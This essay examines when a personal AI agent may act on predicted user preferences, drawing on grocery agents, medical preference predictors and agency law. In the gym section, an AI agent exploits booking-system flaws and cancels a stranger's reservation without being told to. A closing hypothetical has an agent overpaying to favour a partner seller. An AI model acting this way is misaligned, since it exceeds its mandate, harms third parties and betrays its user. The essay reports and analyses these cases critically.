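# Acting on predicted user preferences: what makes it legitimate, and what happens when preferences change

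## What acting on a predicted preference involves

A personal agent is an AI system that keeps a profile of one user and takes actions for them, such as booking a table, buying groceries or answering an email. Users rarely tell the agent everything they want, so it fills the gaps with estimates. A predicted preference is an estimate of what a person wants or will want but has not stated. "Preference" here means a person's ranking of options, such as one coffee above another, or delivery on Friday above delivery on Saturday.

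Software has predicted preferences for decades. Online shops and video services use predictions to decide what to show, and the shopper or viewer decides what to do next. An Indian Express article on delegation to AI says that earlier tools left the decision to act with the consumer, whereas an agent takes over the task and works out the steps. With an agent, a wrong prediction can lead to a charge on the user's card, not just a poor suggestion that they can ignore.

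Acting on a predicted preference raises the question of legitimacy, meaning whether the system is entitled to act on it. This is separate from whether the result is good. If a neighbour lets himself in and repaints a woman's kitchen in exactly the colour she would have picked, the result is good, but she may still be furious. An agent that buys the cheese its user asked for has not overstepped, even if the cheese turns out to be dreadful.

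### One grocery order, step by step

Suppose a woman has asked an agent to keep her kitchen stocked and has connected it to her supermarket account, email and calendar. Several things happen before the agent places an order on Thursday night, and each can go wrong on its own.

The agent starts with records of the user's activity. Dong (2025), in *From Sight to Insight*, divides a person's digital traces into active ones, such as emails, posts and questions, and passive ones, such as the websites the person has visited. A message saying "we're out of rice" would count as active, and a log of what the user looked at in a supermarket's app would count as passive.

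The agent builds a profile from the records. Instinct, a personal agent from a startup of the same name, keeps running notes from its conversations so that preferences carry over, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. A grocery profile might hold a dozen lines, such as oat milk every nine days, one particular coffee, and no peanuts. The notes are much shorter than the records and tend to leave out the reasons for a preference. For example, "no peanuts" may date from one weekend when a nephew with an allergy came to stay.

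The inference for this week is that the oat milk will run out on Saturday, she will want the same brand again, and she will not mind that it now costs forty cents more. The Saturday estimate is close to arithmetic, but the prediction about the price is a guess about what matters to her, and her receipts contain very little evidence about that.

After predicting that a user wants milk, the agent must still decide whether to leave it out, mention it, put it in the basket and ask, or just buy it. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that she wants each of two items, a $3 carton of milk and a $70 joint of beef, and that she loses the full price of any item it buys that she doesn't want. The expected loss from buying is 30 cents for the milk and $7 for the beef. A designer might reasonably let the agent buy the milk but make it ask about the beef, even though it is equally confident about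 both.

Placing the order takes several rounds. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent plans, carries out a step with a tool such as a browser, observes the result and revises the plan. If the oat milk is out of stock at checkout and the agent picks another brand, it is acting on a new prediction of what the woman prefers, and she doesn't know it has made one.

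Last, the agent learns from her response. She keeps the substitute, and the agent logs this as approval, though she may only have thought a refund for a carton of milk wasn't worth the trouble. After a few months, the agent is learning from a purchase history that is partly a record of its own choices.

Simple versions of this exist. In *Clawdbot*, a developer who blogs as jestersimpps describes an add-on for the grocer Picnic that reads a user's order history, infers preferred brands, turns recipes into a basket and completes orders automatically. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an August essay quoted by Fortune (2026) that his agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake each weekend and orders the ingredients.

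### Which preference the agent predicts

A person's stated preferences are how she says she ranks her options, her revealed preferences are the ranking her actions show, and her reflective preferences are the ranking she would hold after thinking it over with the relevant facts. All three can differ, even over a packet of biscuits.

In January the woman told her agent to stop buying chocolate biscuits because she was cutting down on sugar. That is her stated preference. Her revealed preference is different, since she has added them by hand to ten of her last twelve orders, usually two packets at a time because of a discount. If she looked over the receipts, she might decide that she wants just one packet in the house, for her father, who visits on Sundays. Following her instruction would leave him without biscuits, while following her purchases would usually buy more than she wants.

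Purchases are imperfect evidence of a person's preferences because they also depend on what the shop had in stock, that week's prices, and the needs of the rest of the household. Statements can mislead too, because software can permanently store something a person said only once, in a particular mood.

Current products use both stated and revealed preferences. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the company's personal agent as able to act on details a person mentioned only once, which is a use of stated preferences. The Picnic add-on uses revealed preferences. Reflective preferences leave no comparable record, so an agent can learn them only by asking or by inferring them from statements and purchases that may conflict.

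### Recommending, asking, deciding

An agent can use the same estimate of a user's preferences to recommend options, to choose one and ask for confirmation, or to choose without asking. In the grocery example, it would suggest items, fill a basket for the user to approve, or have the groceries delivered.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a product that makes recommendations and leaves any further action to the user. Pulse does research without a prompt, based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar, and delivers personalised updates.

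Most of the big companies' agents at the end of 2026 go one step further by making choices themselves, but they ask before spending money. Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September 2026, makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the user closes the app, and can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, shows a full log of what it has done and plans to do, and will "forget" specific things on request.

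Google's Gemini Spark, announced in May, also works in the background. Google told Android Authority that Spark gets better at learning a user's preferences with use (*Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*). Users have to switch it on and choose which apps it can use (Engadget, *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant*). Adam Coimbra, a director of the Gemini app, said that any sensitive action requires the user's confirmation "as a guarantee" (Aryan, 2026, *Google introduces personalised round-the-clock AI assistant Gemini Spark*). In July the wider rollout still excluded the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*).

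OpenAI released its agents, called dots, to subscribers on two of its more expensive plans on 29 September, CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. By early December, the company had opened them to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". They can order groceries through Instacart, and the user reviews and approves every purchase made through OpenAI's payment wallet. When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained* adds that a dot in this mode can only read, and cannot send messages or change anything in an app. Users can also set rules for when a dot acts alone and when it must ask, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*.

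Some systems ask for approval less often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents and their safety features, gives its highest autonomy rating to Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Once a user had started it, Comet went ahead on its own, while OpenAI's older ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at sensitive operations.

These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and the boundary between asking and deciding is less firm than they suggest. Someone who approves a basket of forty items late at night has authorised the payment but has hardly chosen each item. OpenAI also reports that dots have become less likely to ask for permission a user has already given. Users surely want this, but dots must sometimes predict whether last month's permission covers this month's case.

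Acting on a predicted preference also involves choosing the means. The Indian Express recounts how an Australian man told his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before reservations opened and removed another person from the queue. The agent was right that he wanted the place, but it lacked a mandate, which is the user's authorisation for the means and limits of a task as well as its goal. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* similarly argues that a request to organise someone's finances does not authorise moving the money.

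### What people hand over

These agents need extensive access to be useful. Muse has to connect to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps, which SiliconANGLE points out is far more than Facebook or Instagram have access to. Instinct uses a user's email, messages and calendar, as well as audio, location and screen data, and SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that some early testers were alarmed.

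Many people have accepted these terms. Muse had more than ten million downloads a little over a month after its debut, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Hindustan Times. Instinct admits users only by invitation or from a waiting list, and the company says about 40 per cent of them connect a credit card within three weeks. But downloads may reflect curiosity, and a connected card does not show what its owner lets the agent buy without asking.

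The best evidence so far on what people delegate is the study of Comet by Yang and colleagues. One author is from Harvard and five are from Perplexity, which makes Comet. They drew on hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025, and classified every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 people who used the agent. A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, so ordinary web searches were excluded.

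Personal matters made up 55 per cent of these queries, professional ones 30 per cent and education 16 per cent. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9 per cent. Shopping for goods also made up 9 per cent, but most of that seems to have been browsing rather than buying. Searching for products featured in 6.4 per cent of all agentic queries and summarising product information in 5.2 per cent. Making a purchase was not among the ten most common tasks, the last of which stood at 3.3 per cent.

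The sample leans heavily towards enthusiasts. People who had Comet before its general release were about a third of its users and made two thirds of the agentic queries. The Indian Express also notes that the logs don't record why people felt comfortable handing over a task, or which tasks they refused to hand over. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) provides some evidence about motives, from ethnographic work with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They often felt that using AI had increased their control over their lives, and kept using it partly for that reason. But chatbots mostly talk rather than carry out tasks, so these motives may not explain why people delegate tasks to an agent.

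A bigger gap for this question is that Yang and colleagues kept only queries that users had started themselves. Their data cover people giving an agent a job, but not how people react when an agent acts unasked. Even with these queries, Comet makes a prediction when it judges from a query and its context whether to start the agent. In internal tests, the classifier that controls the browser had a precision of 0.90, so about one in ten of the queries it flagged did not call for action.

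Participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) discussed an agent that would represent them in choosing energy tariffs. They liked the idea, but all of them initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it.

### How a correct prediction can go wrong later

Suppose the agent gets the woman's groceries exactly right in January. By June the same order may be wrong, and the reason matters.

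If the user stops eating meat in March, the weekly chicken in her profile becomes a stale preference, one that the system still stores but she no longer holds. Such a change in preferences, whatever its cause, is called preference drift.

Or her circumstances may have changed while her tastes stayed the same. If her son leaves for university, she may like the same yoghurt but need half as much of it. An agent that interprets her smaller orders as a loss of interest in yoghurt has misunderstood her, even if it buys the right amount.

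The agent may also have changed her preferences. It may have substituted a ready-made sauce one week, which she kept, and then gone on ordering it until she lost the habit of making her own and came to prefer the ready-made one. This is an induced preference shift, a change in preferences caused by the system's own behaviour. It can happen without anyone intending it and without manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. But commercial interest could also encourage such shifts. Hindustan Times reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn money partly from a cut of the transactions it handles.

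Better data helps with the chicken and the yoghurt but not with the sauce, because an up-to-date profile will fit the woman perfectly and the agent's forecasts will look better every month.

There are three views on when an agent may legitimately act on a predicted preference. The first is that it may act when the prediction is accurate. The second is that it may act only if the user has authorised it to make that choice, however accurate its predictions are. The third is that it may act only if the user endorses how the preference arose.

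## The view that an accurate prediction is enough

Suppose the grocery agent buys oat milk on Thursday night, and the woman would have picked oat milk if she had gone to the shop herself. If accuracy is enough, she has no complaint against the agent, because her own preferences determined the purchase and the agent only saved her the trip.

The case for this view is strongest when someone has to decide for a person who can't. Choosing what she would have chosen lets her own values determine the decision, whereas they would count for little if others went by what they think is good for her or what they would want for themselves. Bioethicists have developed this argument in the most detail because hospitals face the problem every day.

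### Deciding for a patient who can't answer

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home one morning. Doctors save her life, but lack of oxygen has badly damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

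In many countries, relatives deciding for a patient who can't decide for herself have to use substituted judgement, which means making the choice she would have made, rather than the one they prefer or even the one they think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of this standard. The first is a factual question about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she had the capacity. The second is a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Even a perfect prediction answers only the factual question, so anyone who thinks accuracy is enough still has to defend the moral claim.

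The usual defence appeals to autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own choices and values. S can't govern her life now, but she once could, and following the values she held then is a way of respecting that. Medical knowledge often can't settle the decision, because whether a longer life is worth severe disability, for example, depends on how the patient would weigh the two.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key decision when it is due. Most people never write an advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would want if they lost that capacity. Their relatives have to guess, often wrongly and often in great distress.

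Patients seem to care a lot about whether others guess their wishes correctly. Earp and his co-authors cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. If most people valued having their family decide for its own sake, that figure should have been higher.

### Predicting from people like the patient

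In 2010, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid for predicting patients' preferences, according to the review *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences*. Wendler had already worked on a cruder treatment indicator, based on the preferences of the American public as a whole, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). The indicator did not account for a patient's religion, age or gender, or for how invasive the treatment was, although people refuse a breathing tube more readily than a pill.

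To build Rid and Wendler's Patient Preference Predictor, researchers would survey a large, representative sample of the public. Respondents would say what treatment they wanted in imagined medical situations, and give details such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would find correlations between those details and the answers. For a patient like S, staff would enter her details and her condition, and the program would estimate how likely she was to want the treatment. Her family and doctors would weigh the estimate alongside everything else they knew, though in some versions of the proposal the program might take over part of their role.

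Suppose 400 of the respondents are young women with a background like S's, and 300 of them would refuse tube feeding in her condition. The program would estimate a 75 per cent chance that S would refuse. It would give the same estimate for any of the other 100 women if she were in S's condition, even though she would want the feeding.

### Predicting from the patient's own records

The personalised version that Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, propose is meant to pick out those 100 women. They would take a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and fine-tune it for each patient, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised body of text. The model keeps its general command of language, but its answers lean towards the new material.

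The text could include emails, blog posts, health records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors. While still well, a person could also fill in questionnaires about treatment or work through choices, perhaps as a game on her phone, in which she has to give up one thing she values to get another. After she has lost capacity, relatives could add what they know. Developers could give a medical questionnaire more weight than a shopping history by training the model on the questionnaire more often.

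The result would be a digital twin, a model built from one person's data to answer or choose as that person would. Relatives and doctors could question it about the decision they face. It is supposed to estimate which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her (including how much say her family should have), and how firmly she would hold both preferences. For S, it might predict that she would very probably want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would refuse it.

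This was only a proposal in 2024. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they are still working on their own prototype. They also report that another team's prototype, built with different machine-learning methods, predicted roughly as well as relatives usually do. Two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal.

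### The case for helping people who can still choose

Someone shopping for a laptop can speak for herself, so the argument from S's case doesn't directly apply to her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a different reason to let software predict what suits her: she may be better off. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", tools that use some information about a person and her preferences to recommend one option or a short list. A buyer might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for at least eight hours. The engine finds the few that qualify, so she doesn't have to read forty specifications.

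Choice engines could also prevent mistakes. Many people have present bias, giving today's costs too much weight and later ones too little. Sunstein imagines a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer deterred by the higher price ends up $7,200 worse off. Sunstein uses the term "internalities" for such losses, which people impose on their future selves.

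His other main argument is that measures aimed at everybody often help the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can lead people with good self-control to drink less, while having much less effect on people who struggle with self-control. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing the warnings. A choice engine could treat the two groups differently. In a talk covered by The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, Sunstein gave the example of a buyer with no interest in electric cars. The engine would suggest a relatively economical petrol model to that buyer.

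A choice engine can be more or less paternalistic. For a pension, it might show an employee some suitable plans, make her click through several warnings before she picks one with high fees, or block that choice. Sunstein wants people to remain largely free to choose otherwise. He also warns that companies could build choice engines to exploit the biases these engines are supposed to correct.

Sunstein's case and the argument from S's case need different predictions, as the car example shows. If a buyer is present-biased, an accurate prediction is that he would choose the cheaper car. A choice engine that recommends the fuel-efficient one is predicting what would be good for him, or perhaps what he would choose if he thought clearly about petrol.

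Defenders of the medical predictors have faced the same split. Earp and colleagues imagine a patient who would refuse medicine through a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. They now agree with a critic, Schwan, that the predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led him to refuse it. This is sensible for a man with a needle phobia who wants to live. But the aim is no longer simply to choose what the person would have chosen, and the prediction becomes much harder to check, because people leave records of what they chose but rarely of what they would have chosen without fear or haste.

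In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 German anaesthetists and internists about a preference predictor. One respondent made a complaint that also applies to this view: "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate". A competent patient may refuse a drip because she hates needles, and a predictor that corrects for that fear takes the option away from her once she loses capacity.

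Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* raises a similar worry about choice engines, arguing that their greatest danger is that they work. Liberals such as Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that people know their own situation best. If software knows better, that defence fails, and the freedom to reject its advice starts to look like a freedom to make mistakes. Sunstein has an answer, because in *Liberal AI* (2026) he also bases freedom of choice on autonomy and individual dignity, which don't depend on the chooser knowing best. But someone who gives that answer can't also hold that an accurate prediction is enough.

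### Objections to how a predictor reaches its answer

Several critics allow that a medical predictor might be accurate but object to what its predictions are based on. As Earp and colleagues report the debate, the strong form of John's view is that a decision for a formerly competent patient should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that she herself considered or would have considered. O'Neil requires that the prediction be based on information the patient would accept, or at least not reject, as having properly shaped her preferences.

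Suppose S had been a nurse on an intensive care ward, where she saw patients on feeding tubes every week. She might well accept a prediction based on her job but be insulted by one based on her insurance status. If both details improve the prediction equally, someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to leave either out.

Earp and colleagues reply that the personalised predictor does better here because it uses what the patient wrote and did. This is a good reply to the worry about insurance status, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Other critics point out that people use social media to present their lives as they want others to see them, and S might not accept her holiday posts as grounds for a decision about her death. Earp and colleagues would let people rule out such sources in advance. They fairly add that people also polish their answers when they discuss end-of-life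 care with a doctor.

Some critics, again including John, say that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues think these critics hold software to a higher standard than families. Suppose a son correctly reports, from a recent conversation, that his father wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma, but the son doesn't know why. Few people would say that acting on the report fails to respect the father. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

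The example supports the predictor less than it seems to. The son's report carries weight largely because his father told him what he wanted, so the doctors receive the father's own decision through his son. A model that infers the same preference from ten years of email has no such decision to relay. Its prediction would be better justified if it could show its evidence, as Earp and colleagues hope it will. They give the example of an old email in which a man, saddened by a friend's father's stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that. The family could read the email and judge for themselves how strongly it supports the prediction.

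A related complaint is that statistics alone are the wrong basis for a decision about an individual. Most people would not want a court to make a company pay for a taxi accident just because it owns 80 per cent of the taxis in town. Many of the German doctors reacted similarly to the predictor. The risk they raised most often was dehumanised decision-making, with 146 mentions, and one wrote that a decision based on demographic data is not an individual one.

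Part of the answer is that a correlation can help predict a preference without explaining it. A hospital can use S's age to estimate what she wants without assuming that her age is why she wants it. Medicine also routinely uses treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. When another group of critics demanded certainty that a decision would match the patient's preferences, Earp and colleagues replied that no relative could meet that standard, and that perhaps the patient couldn't either.

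These replies seem right for S, because the alternative to a statistical guess is somebody else's guess. Unlike a court, which can decline to hold the taxi company liable, S's doctors must either continue the feeding or stop it. Still, personal data may not solve the problem. Starke and Jox warned that a fine-tuned model could revert to the views most common in its original training data, and S would then get the majority's answer again, written in her own style. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical question to be tested.

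Mainz raises a different objection, which is that patients can have preferences about how others work out what they want. A woman might be content with the treatment a model picks for her and still hate the thought of it reading her messages to her sister. Earp and colleagues reply that people could limit the sources a predictor uses, provide better ones, or decline it altogether. That would meet the objection, but only because using the predictor would then depend on the patient's permission as well as its accuracy.

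### Annoni's challenge

Marco Annoni, an ethicist at Italy's National Research Council, goes further. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving patients the right treatment and respecting their autonomy are different things, however good the prediction is. The argument he opposes runs roughly as follows:

1. Substituted judgement allows others to respect the autonomy of patients who have lost capacity.
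2. Respecting their autonomy means choosing what they would choose.
3. To choose what they would choose, one must know which treatment they prefer.
4. The personalised predictor can identify that preference.
5. So using the predictor respects their autonomy.

Annoni leaves aside whether the predictor can identify preferences. He denies that respecting autonomy just means satisfying preferences, and he doubts that anyone can respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. In his view, autonomy requires the person's actual consent to the specific thing in question.

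Annoni supports this with a case in which a doctor gives a competent patient a placebo without telling her, reasonably assuming that she would prefer this. He argues that if a decision that fits a patient's values is enough to respect her autonomy when she is unconscious, it should also be enough when she is awake. That would mean the doctor did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms depending on the circumstances. If a patient can decide, her current choice comes first, and deceiving her undermines it no matter how well the placebo fits her values. If she can't, doctors should look to her advance directive or, failing that, her more general values, even if they have to infer them. This respects her less fully than following her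 own choice would, but more than relying solely on other people's view of her best interests. They add that Annoni's standard would also rule out emergency treatment of unconscious patients and repeat prescriptions for chronic illnesses.

I don't think the disagreement matters much for S. Annoni would still allow hospitals to use the predictor, because it could honour a patient's unique identity and take some of the burden off her relatives. But the reply defeats the claim that accuracy is enough. Earp and colleagues think the doctor wronged the patient even if he predicted her preference perfectly. They say they know of nobody who seriously argues that respecting autonomy means only satisfying someone's treatment preferences.

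### What carries over to a user who can answer

The woman with the grocery agent is awake and has her phone, so by the standard that Earp and colleagues apply to competent patients, what she decides now outranks any prediction about her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* likewise starts from the principle that people should make their own healthcare decisions whenever possible. But *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the question of whether doctors might one day use predictors to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, though it doesn't recommend this.

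Buying milk unasked is still very different from giving someone a placebo. The doctor hides what he is doing, whereas the agent's purchase appears in a log, and the woman hasn't made a decision about this week's milk that the agent could overrule. A repeat prescription is a closer comparison. The pharmacy doesn't ask the patient for her reasons every month, but it relies on her having agreed to the medicine once and predicts only that she hasn't changed her mind.

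Asking has drawbacks too. Sunstein (2017) points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that making them do so overrides their wishes. For example, a woman who has delegated her grocery shopping probably doesn't want to be asked about every item.

If only outcomes matter, and her answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when the expected loss from acting without asking, (1 − *p*) × *L*, is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the agent is right, *L* is the loss if it is wrong, and *c* is the burden on her of answering a question. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 30 cents for the milk and $7 for the beef. If an interruption is as bad for her as losing 50 cents, the agent should buy the milk and ask about the beef.

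S can't be asked, so a predictor is useful if it does better than her relatives. The grocery agent can ask the woman, and her answer is nearly always better evidence of what she wants than a model's estimate. A level of accuracy that would be useful in S's case could therefore be a poor reason to act for someone who can easily be reached by phone.

The calculation also leaves out whether she wants to make the choice herself. An agent might predict her vote almost perfectly, but that wouldn't entitle it to cast her ballot. She may also want to choose her mother's present herself, but not care who chooses the bin bags. The agent could predict which choices she wants to make herself, but then it would need a second prediction to justify acting on the first, when she could simply tell it.

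The argument from S's case applies best to agents when nobody can reach the user. Suppose an airline cancels a user's connecting flight while she is over the Atlantic, and the evening plane has one seat left. Her agent must take it or let it go, and doing what she would have done seems the most respectful way to decide. But she knew that airlines cancel flights, and she could have told the agent before she left what it was allowed to book.

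## The view that the user must have authorised the choice

A man is fairly sure that his neighbour would lend him her ladder, because she has lent it to many of their other neighbours. If he takes it from her shed while she is at work, he may have predicted her answer correctly, but he still doesn't have her permission. If she had told him that morning that he could take it, he would have had permission even if she secretly hoped he wouldn't.

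On this view, a personal agent is in the same position as the man. Its prediction is evidence of what the user wants, but its right to act comes from her authorisation.

Someone who thinks accuracy is enough might answer that the neighbour prefers to be asked, and that a fuller prediction would have included this. They might add that some neighbours borrow from each other's sheds for years without asking. But those neighbours have usually come to an understanding, which each has accepted through what they say and do. The man has no such understanding with his neighbour if he has only predicted that she would say yes, just as a woman hasn't made a promise merely because her friends can tell that she would make it if asked.

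### Why a choice counts for more than a prediction

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* develops this argument for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. It argues that a predictor's output differs in kind from preferences that patients have deliberately formed, reflected on and authorised for use in later decisions. It gives two reasons for putting the patient's own instructions first.

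One reason to favour an advance directive over a predictor is that it is better evidence, because it records a preference the patient really had, whereas a predictor estimates what she would probably prefer. This is the weaker reason. Many directives are too vague for the decision at hand, as the paper concedes, and a model trained on ten years of a woman's emails might one day be a better guide to her wishes than a form she filled in hurriedly in 2009. If evidence were all that mattered, doctors should follow the model in that case.

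The other reason comes from Buchanan and Brock. They think a directive is performative, meaning that writing it changes what others may do, so it is a mistake to treat it as just especially good evidence of what the patient wants. Signing a lease, for example, makes someone a tenant as well as showing that he would like to live there. In the same way, a patient who refuses a treatment in advance has exercised her right to decide. If she never made that decision, even a perfect predictor can only describe what she would have decided, and she has not exercised her right.

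The leading defenders of preference predictors also put a patient's own instructions ahead of any prediction. Others have given prediction a larger role with the "autonomy algorithm", which would use health records and social media activity to estimate whether a patient would consent to a treatment. Under one proposal, its prediction would have the authority to settle the decision, ahead of the family, when the patient has no legally authorised surrogate.

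Predictions can also help people to give instructions. A "resuscitation decision algorithm" would show a person how often people like her choose resuscitation when the chance of leaving hospital alive is above 30 per cent. She could then accept that choice as her own or change it. A personal agent could similarly tell a user that she usually takes the cheaper flight when it saves more than $80, and ask whether to do this without checking in future. If she says yes, her answer turns the inference into an instruction and gives the agent its right to act, although the way it words the question may influence her. The same paper warns that AI tools for planning care may nudge people towards particular choices.

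### What a mandate has to settle

Suppose the traveller whose connection was cancelled while she was over the Atlantic had left her agent an instruction before take-off. If she missed the connection, the agent was to get her to Lisbon that night by booking one economy seat through her own airline account for no more than $400. The permission would end when she landed, or earlier if she withdrew it.

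This authorisation sets the goal, the permitted means, the scope and the duration, and leaves her able to revoke it. Leaving out any of these gives the agent freedom she may not have intended. With no limit on means, it might charge her employer's card or invent a medical emergency to get priority. With no end date, it might use the same permission to buy another seat next spring.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) builds several of these parts into a definition of a user's right to let a machine act through her account. The right is revocable, because a user who can't withdraw access has come close to giving her account away. The agent acts as her representative, not as the account holder, and may do only what her account privileges and her authorisation both allow. Engineers draw similar limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts scoped delegation, which restricts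 things like resources, operations, time and purpose, with unscoped grants that an agent can reuse across tasks. Connecting a whole email account with no further instructions can easily amount to an unscoped grant.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with the gaps that every instruction leaves. An agent acts for a principal, the person who gives the instructions, and has implied authority to do whatever he can reasonably understand the task to need. Suppose the principal tells him to spend up to $100 on sending a document so that it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier costs $95, and the postal service costs $75 but has been unreliable lately. He may reasonably choose the $95 carrier, but if he spends $150, he may have to cover the extra $50 himself.

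If authority can be implied, the agent must again make predictions, but only about what the principal can reasonably have meant by her instruction. The traveller's agent may know from her messages that she would love a whole week in Lisbon, but her instruction only lets it choose between two evening flights. Other cases are harder. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. An instruction to buy groceries at the best price is clear enough until bird flu makes eggs expensive, and then the agent must guess whether to pay the higher price or go without.

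A principal can also be bound by something she never authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes ostensible authority, which arises when a third party believes, because of the principal's words or conduct, that the agent may act for her, and reasonably relies on that belief. A hotel might hold the traveller to a booking on that basis. The rule protects the hotel, but it doesn't show that the agent was entitled to make the booking.

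The law also recognises agency of necessity, a narrow exception that doesn't depend on the principal's consent. An agent that books the last seat home for a traveller who left no instructions and can't be reached is in a similar position. The emergency and the impossibility of asking her would justify the booking, so an agent that could have sent her a message can't rely on the exception.

### The gym waiting list

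The Australian gym case shows what can happen when an instruction leaves most of this open. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates it to 30 April 2026. Bird, the head of AI at an Australian firm, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. He wanted to automate booking for classes that filled up quickly, according to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026).

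According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the gym's website showed members a limit on how far ahead they could book, but the booking system didn't enforce it. The agent discovered this and reserved places months beyond the limit. Later, Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the software didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through.

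The agent then told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third, according to the messages in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. He told it to put the other person back, but it had no way to. It produced an apology, and he had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

Bird did want a better place, but in these accounts he asked whether he could have one. A passenger who asks a ticket clerk whether there is an earlier train hasn't bought a ticket for it. The agent treated Bird's question as an instruction, so it was acting on a prediction even about his goal.

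The means are a clearer problem. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, said that the agent had achieved the task in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved. It used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which a system technically meets its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. Bird never ruled out cancelling somebody else's booking, but hardly anyone asking about a gym class would think to, and implied authority exists partly so that people don't have to. No human assistant could reasonably have taken Bird's question as permission to cancel a stranger's booking.

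A better prediction would have prevented the harm in this case, since Bird tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he learned of it. But if the agent had been acting for a more ruthless member who would have been delighted by the cancellation, it would have removed the stranger even if it had predicted his preferences perfectly.

An explicit order from this man wouldn't have made the removal legitimate either, because the place on the list belonged to someone else. Under the definition in *Delegation Rights*, a user can pass on only the privileges he has. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) likewise holds that an agent acts for its user only within limits that would also constrain the user. On this view, a mandate is therefore necessary but not always sufficient.

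The power to revoke did little good here, because Bird could stop the agent but couldn't give the stranger's place back. That is a reason to set tighter limits on steps that nobody can undo. ASD recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly when other people or outside services may be involved. The person who lost the place had no say, and IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone told them why their booking had disappeared.

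### Loyalty to the user

An agent can also stay within its mandate and still work against the user. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item at less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

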